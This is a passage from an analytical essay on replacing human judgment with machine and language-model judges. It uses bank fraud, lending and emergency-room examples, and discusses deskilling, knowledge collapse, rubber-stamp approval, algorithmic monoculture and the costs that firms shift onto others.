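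The groups are more useful for deciding which patients need a doctor's judgment. One policy left only the most informative group to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed hospital care and 53.6% of those who didn't, while the doctors admitted 99.7% and 77.0%. If 420 of every 1,000 patients need hospital care, this policy would send home about 10 more of them than the doctors would and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. It is better only if missing one serious case is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Medical guidelines require such rules to catch at least 99% of serious cases, which suggests that missing one is much worse than that.

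The test can show that doctors make better predictions for some patients, but somebody still has to supply the payoffs. As in the bail study, a difference in payoffs can also look like an error, for example when a doctor admits a low-risk patient who lives alone and far from help.

### When the expert changes the outcome

Suppose a college adviser learns that a student is about to drop out for lack of money and finds a grant that allows the student to stay. In the records, the adviser appears to have spent time on someone who was never at risk. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) proved in *Discretion in the Loop* that it is impossible to tell from records alone whether experts aimed their help well in such cases, because the help affects the results.

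They could still look for a weaker sign of expertise in records of 5,269 meetings between five advisers and their students at Georgia State University. If advisers use facts that the data lack, their choices should be related to later results even among students who look alike in the data. The researchers found this relationship for five kinds of intervention and estimated that about two-thirds of what the advisers did was plausibly guided by such facts. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. The relationship is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, since help given at random could also be related to later results if it worked.

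A firm can sometimes record this kind of information. A hospital can add a question about blood thinners, and a bank can store a transcript of the reviewer's telephone call. But a model may be given a fact and not use it. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a specific risk, such as a large legal settlement, into the financial reports of 12 companies and asked language models whether to sell the shares. In a short report, the risk raised their main model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. As they added unrelated text, the effect faded until they could not distinguish it from that of a neutral paragraph. Even in the longest reports, the model could state the risk correctly for all 12 companies when asked.

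Restating the key facts just before the decision raised the effect in the longest reports to 8.5 points, more than twice the effect in the short report. It isn't clear which effect is the right size. A bank that adds call transcripts to its files should therefore check whether changing a fact in the transcript changes the verdict by a sensible amount.

### Cases unlike the past

Alur and colleagues' framework assumes that future patients will resemble past ones, as almost all methods of learning from data do. Suppose a hurricane forces thousands of the bank's customers to leave home, and they start booking hotels hundreds of miles away. The fraud detector works well and gives a booking a 10% chance of fraud. With its usual payoffs of 1 and −49, the bank would refuse anything above 2%. But refusing an honest customer may now leave a family without shelter. If the bank counts that as a loss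 of 20, the cutoff becomes

21 / (21 + 49) = 30%.

The bank should approve the booking. A judge that learned its payoffs from the log will refuse it, along with every other booking between 2% and 30%, because no past refusal had such consequences. An alarm for unusual payments may not help, since a hotel booking looks ordinary and only its importance to the customer has changed.

A human reviewer has no experience of this situation either, but can work out from general knowledge that being refused a hotel room in a hurricane is worse than being refused a pair of shoes. A language model can probably work this out too, because its training text covers hurricanes, but only if someone tells it about this one and lets it depart from the bank's usual payoffs. The risk is therefore greatest for a judge that has learned only from the bank's log.

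Even when nothing unusual happens, people sometimes change their criteria because they hear a good reason. Suppose a reviewer has always refused payments to one money-transfer service because many of them are fraudulent. A customer then explains that her parents live on what she sends them, and the reviewer realizes that the bank has been giving too little weight to the harm such refusals do. A model that perfectly fits the reviewer's decisions up to that day has learned the criteria the reviewer has just abandoned. More decisions from the same period would not help. Asking reviewers to record their reasons would help a little, because the bank could then see which decisions rested on the belief that refusals do little harm. But reviewers can't list in advance every argument that would change their minds.

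### Telling lost error from lost value

Some of what a machine leaves out is inconsistency that makes human judgment worse. Alur and colleagues (2023) cite a finding that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Goldberg's models of psychologists did better than the psychologists because they left out this kind of inconsistency.

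Writing criteria down can also remove prejudice. If a bank's reviewers treat customers with foreign names more harshly, a rubric that doesn't mention names gives them no weight, but a judge trained on the reviewers' decisions may learn their prejudice. The judge would then predict those decisions better than the rubric does, and the difference would look like an articulability gap. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant influences, but their data still record what people rewarded, which may differ from what was good, since citations, for example, reflect attention as well as merit.

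Even when people know something useful, keeping them involved may not recover it. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that a person can use an AI's predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person.

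To find out what it loses by relying on a learned judge, a bank could study payments that the judge scores the same but its reviewers would treat differently. Suppose the judge gives each of these payments a 4% chance of fraud, and a reviewer would approve half of them. The bank approves a random 500 from each half and waits. If 5 of the 500 that the reviewer would have approved turn out to be fraudulent, and 35 of the other 500 do, the reviewer knows something about fraud that the judge's score doesn't capture. If 20 in each group are fraudulent, the reviewer's choices don't help predict fraud in these payments.

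When a bank reviewer's choices differ from a model's predictions, the differences may still reflect something the reviewer values. To check, the bank can show the reviewer the same files some months later, including whatever the customer said on the phone. If the second set of choices matches the first only half the time, as coin tosses would, the differences were noise. If the choices mostly match, the bank can change one detail at a time, such as the customer's name or how long they have had an account, to find out which details affect the choices. It can then tell the reviewer and ask whether those details should count.

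| Result | What the learned judge leaves out | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's choices predict fraud | Information | Record the missing fact, or leave these payments to the reviewer |
| They don't predict fraud and don't repeat | Noise | Leave it out |
| They repeat, and the reviewer defends the reason | Probably a value | Consider adding it to the payoffs |
| They repeat, and the reviewer rejects the reason | Bias | Leave it out |

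The emergency-room studies cover only the first row, which is the easiest to establish because there are outcomes to check. The third row is marked "probably" because people can also defend a prejudice. One reviewer might say that customers of twenty years deserve more trust, and another might say the same of customers with familiar names. Both cases would fall in the third row, so the bank's managers have to decide which reasons they accept.

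## What changes when people stop judging

A bank can compare a model trained to judge cases with its human reviewers only while the reviewers still decide cases. Once the model decides everything, reviewers get less practice and the log fills with the model's verdicts. These effects build up over years, and some of the harm falls on people outside the bank.

### Losing practice

Reviewers who refuse payments and deal with the customers who complain learn how harmful a wrong refusal is. Someone who only watches a machine refuse payments does not get that experience.

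*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites three studies that measured losses of skill in other kinds of work. After experienced endoscopists began using AI routinely to find precancerous growths in the bowel, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. School students with an AI tutor without safeguards solved more problems while they had it, but after losing it they scored below classmates who had never used it. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and became worse at reading and debugging code on their own.

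All three studies measured how well people find things out or solve problems with right answers. An endoscopist can miss a growth without changing their view of how bad a missed cancer would be. The studies therefore don't show that people lose the ability to work out payoffs when they stop judging, though this is a plausible conjecture because people learn many payoffs from experience. The endoscopists' figures also compare two periods, so something else that changed between them may explain the difference.

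### Who learns from whom

At work, people pass on judgment that they can't put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how automation can disrupt this transfer even if no junior employee loses a job.

In the model, people spend one period of their lives as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Because the best experts train several novices each, their methods spread and the average level of skill rises. If each working expert has R novices, output in the long run grows every generation by a factor of

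R^θ,

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when outstanding experts are less rare.

Ide illustrates this with θ = 0.5 and machines that are twice as productive as novices. Automating more of the junior tasks reduces R from 1.7 to 1.2. Output is immediately 68% higher than it would have been, partly because the displaced novices go to work for less skilled experts who previously had no staff. But those novices learn less, and later pass on less. Growth falls from 30% to 10% per generation, and after three generations output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation.

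Novices could prevent some of this if they could pay for good training. But they have little money, and they can't borrow against what they will learn because a lender can't repossess knowledge. The most they can offer is to work for nothing. Suppose an unpaid novice is worth €30,000 to a leading loan officer, and a machine that does the same tasks is worth €40,000 after its costs. The officer gains €10,000 by choosing the machine. If the novice then trains with a weaker officer and earns €60,000 less over a career, the novice and the leading officer are together €50,000 worse off. The novice would have been willing to pay the leading officer more than €10,000 to keep the place.

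In Ide's model, there is therefore more automation than is best for society if future incomes are given enough weight. With the illustrative figures, and ignoring the cost of the machines, automation lowers total welfare when each generation's income is given more than about 62% of the weight of the previous generation's.

An earlier version of the paper, with a different model, gave rough figures for the United States.

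| | Small disruption | Large disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level positions lost | 5% | 30% |
| Initial gain in output | 0.71% | 7% |
| Year by which the gain is gone | 2050 | 2055 |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | −2.72% | −14.15% |
| Long-run output if the positions return in 2055 | −0.36% | −0.01% |

The permanent losses of positions correspond to 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points less growth a year. Ide has since replaced the model behind these figures, so they are more useful for showing how small annual losses accumulate than as forecasts.

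Automation can also increase the number of novices who learn from an expert. Suppose an expert runs two projects with four novices each. If automation cuts this to three novices per project but reduces supervision enough for the expert to run three projects, nine people learn from the expert instead of eight. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better. In one study, firms that adopted it reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. A Danish study, however, found widespread use of chatbots but little effect on earnings. The model depends on where displaced juniors go and whom they learn from, and there is still hardly any evidence on either.

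### When shared knowledge runs down

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a loss of knowledge that spreads beyond the workplace. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Someone who works through a hard case learns about that case and adds a little to what everyone knows. Only the first benefit goes to the person making the effort, so people ignore the second when deciding how much effort to make. An AI that gives good advice on particular cases makes that effort less worthwhile, so the community learns less.

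General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures it by its precision X, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate. If people's combined effort adds E to the precision each period, and changes in the world add Σ² to the variance, the next period's precision is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E)).

With Σ² = 0.05, people have to add E = 1 every period to keep general knowledge, X, at 4. If AI permanently halved their effort, X would gradually fall to about 2.9. But in this model, knowing about a particular case is useless without general knowledge, so the fall in X makes effort even less rewarding, and people reduce it further.

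Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When X is small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If ε is the elasticity of effort (the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in its reward), halving X divides the effort people choose by 2^(ε/2). With ε = 2, effort falls only to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge doesn't disappear. With ε = 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the remaining knowledge, and it disappears.

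The long-run outcome depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it in the long run, and once the AI is accurate enough, every community does. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it at any finite level of accuracy. In both cases, under a technical condition, the welfare that a high-knowledge community can sustain may rise at first as the AI becomes more accurate, but eventually falls.

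An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward for effort would reduce effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate this number, and criticize their assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI-generated data partly replaces human effort, and some general knowledge then survives even in a collapse. They also mention AI's help in designing new proteins, which suggests that the original assumption is already wrong for some sciences.

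Both kinds of knowledge in this model are things that people try to predict, so the model applies to judgment only where working out a payoff means learning a fact, such as how refusals usually affect customers.

Some evidence suggests that people now share less of their reasoning. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Knowledge may not have fallen along with public discussion. Programmers could be working through the same problems in private chats, which an AI company may be able to learn from but other programmers can't.

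One remedy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is to deliberately make the AI's advice less accurate, which Kallel and El Louadi consider politically infeasible. Better sharing of what people learn always helps in the model, and a bank can do this on a small scale by having reviewers write up hard cases for one another.

### Values that go out of date

A learned judge needs new human decisions to keep up with changing values, but people stop making those decisions once the judge replaces them. Suppose the bank's reviewers come to believe that refusing an honest customer does harm worth 1, in addition to the profit of 1 that the bank gives up. With a loss of 49 on each fraud, the cutoff should rise from 2% to 2/51, or 3.9%. But if the machine already makes every decision, the log contains only the machine's decisions, and a new model trained on it will learn the old 2% cutoff.

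The bank could leave a random 5% of payments to reviewers who can't see the machine's decision. They would approve payments that have a 3% chance of fraud. But the machine would refuse the other 95% of such payments, so a model trained on the whole log would predict a 95% chance of refusal. The bank has to record who made each decision and learn its payoffs only from the reviewers' decisions.

Even those decisions may not be independent of the machine. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that AI can shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Reviewers who have seen a machine refuse thousands of payments at 3% may start to see 3% as risky. Removing the machine's decisions from the log would not remove this influence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno present this feedback loop largely as a conjecture and call for research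 to measure it.

The best-known evidence on training models with machine-made data concerns generated content, not verdicts. Both papers cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Verdicts could narrow in a similar way. If 10% of reviewers would approve a certain kind of payment and the machine always follows the majority, the next model's training data will contain no approvals of that kind of payment.

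Training on machine-made judgments can work, as Bai and colleagues' assistant showed. But people had written the principles it was trained on, and the researchers did not test many rounds of training without new human input.

Retraining more often may not solve the problem either. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people and in turn influences what they learn. In this model, if the AI updates too quickly, almost no choice of training weights reliably improves people's learning. AI systems trained on local or specialized data do improve it, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. By this reasoning, a bank may be better off with a judge trained on its own reviewers' decisions than with one shared by the whole industry.

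### Approval without control

Many firms have a person approve what the machine recommends. Like the loan officer who has no time to look at some kinds of case, this person may have formal authority without effective control. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 scored payments in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper look at a file takes five minutes, the reviewer can examine at most 96, and the machine's recommendation decides the other 304.

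More time doesn't help if the file no longer contains the information that matters. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how this can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst might write that a loan is safe as long as the borrower's largest customer renews its contract. An AI summary leaves out the condition, a manager turns the summary into a recommendation, and an executive approves it. The executive is responsible for the loan but never saw the condition its safety depended on. Hill offers a theory but no data on how often this happens. It could happen without AI too, but AI lets firms produce and combine summaries much faster.

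Singh and colleagues cite a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Part of the difficulty is that when errors are rarer, reviewers need a larger reward for each one they find. If checking a case takes €2 worth of effort and the bank pays only for errors found, it must pay €40 per error to cover that effort when the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and €2,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

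Experiments show that people can rely on machines too much or too little. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a 2023 field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI made their work faster and better on tasks it could handle. On a task it could not solve correctly, consultants who used it did about 19 percentage points worse than those who worked without it, because they followed its confident wrong answers. Brookings attributes this to a lack of expertise, but that can't be the whole explanation if similar consultants did better on their own. Current models might well solve that task, but the tendency to follow wrong answers would still matter when they make other mistakes.

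Radiologists had the opposite problem in a study that Singh and colleagues cite. They gave AI predictions too little weight and combined them badly with what they already knew, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

A bank can test its own reviewers by adding recommendations that it knows are wrong and counting how many they approve. For a pure payoff judgment, it could take cases on which its senior reviewers have already agreed and reverse the recommendation. If the reviewers approve nearly all of these, the approval step provides little control.

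### What the firm gains and others lose

Suppose that handing over judgment gains a firm G per case, net of its own losses from mistakes, and costs other people E. The firm will hand over judgment whenever G is positive, but society benefits only if G is greater than E. When G is between 0 and E, the firm hands over judgment even though society loses.

In the earlier loan example, a learned judge with a 10% error rate earned the bank 3.9 more per case than a person did. Half of its mistakes, or 5% of cases, deny a customer the larger loan when it would have paid off. If each of these costs the customer 100 and the other mistakes cost customers nothing, E is 5. Subtracting E from the bank's gain leaves a loss of 1.1 per case for everyone combined.

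Customers could recover some of this loss by appealing to someone able to change the decision, but not if the reviewer can only repeat the machine's score. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno contrast doctors and lawyers, who are accountable for their advice, with language models, which may leave the user no recourse. If the bank had to pay for wrongful refusals, it would bear part of E itself.

Training is another benefit that the firm shares with others. Suppose it costs a bank €3,000 a year to keep a reviewer in practice, and the skill is worth €4,000 to whoever employs the reviewer next year. If the reviewer has a 40% chance of leaving, the bank expects to get back only €2,400, so it would lose money on the training despite a total gain of €1,000. Each bank may also hope to recruit reviewers that other banks have trained. Brookings calls the result a coordination failure, because if no bank hires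 juniors, there will eventually be no experienced reviewers to recruit.

Competition for staff can reduce this problem. In Singh and colleagues' model, employers can't outbid one another on pay, so they compete by offering jobs that build skills. A bank can then attract better reviewers by letting them make real decisions. But this can shift practice towards people who are already fairly skilled, whereas a firm that didn't have to compete for staff would give the most practice to the least skilled. Banks also have a stronger reason to teach what is useful only to them, such as how they treat particular clients, because reviewers can't use that knowledge at a competitor. Banks are therefore likely to underinvest most in judgment that any employer could use.

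Firms also ignore the value of disagreeing with one another. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five refuse only one honest applicant in 100,000. A shared machine judge lowers each bank's error rate to 8%, so every bank gains by adopting it, but the banks now make the same mistakes, and 8,000 honest applicants in 100,000 can't get a loan from any of them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite theoretical work on this risk, called algorithmic monoculture. They add that using different models, or different information about each customer, would reduce it.

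The points above do not depend on how automation affects consumer spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models that effect and finds that firms automate too much because each ignores how its own automation reduces demand for its rivals' products.

### Benefits outside the firm

Other people can also gain from machine judgment, in which case E may be negative and a firm may hand over too little. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between an AI's advice and none. Brookings cites a study of about 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% and made little difference to the most experienced. The study measured this gain from wider access to expertise in work done with the AI's help. But the model in the earlier version of Ide's paper suggests that novices who expect such help later have less reason to learn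 from experts now.

AI could also teach judgment directly. The Brookings commentary cites psychologist Benjamin Bloom's classic finding that one-to-one tutoring beats group teaching by about two standard deviations. It accepts that AI could in principle provide such tutoring cheaply, but objects that students mostly ask for answers, not hints. This is one university professor's observation. The school experiment supports it for a tutor without safeguards, but a better-designed tutor might do well.

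Firms can also change how their staff use AI. Singh and colleagues mention rules that make people commit to a judgment before consulting AI, and Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem first. At the bank, such a rule would keep reviewers in practice and produce decisions made before they saw the AI's output for that case.

People who no longer decide individual cases might move on to higher-level judgment, such as setting the bank's payoffs. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if this work adds to shared knowledge, the mechanism behind knowledge collapse fails. The workplace studies they cite show faster and sometimes better work, but not what people did with the effort they saved. Ide cites an estimate that 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940, which gives some historical support to the idea that people would move on to new work. But the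 people who set a bank's payoffs today may have learned the consequences of refusing payments by deciding individual cases, and it is unclear whether their successors could learn them any other way.
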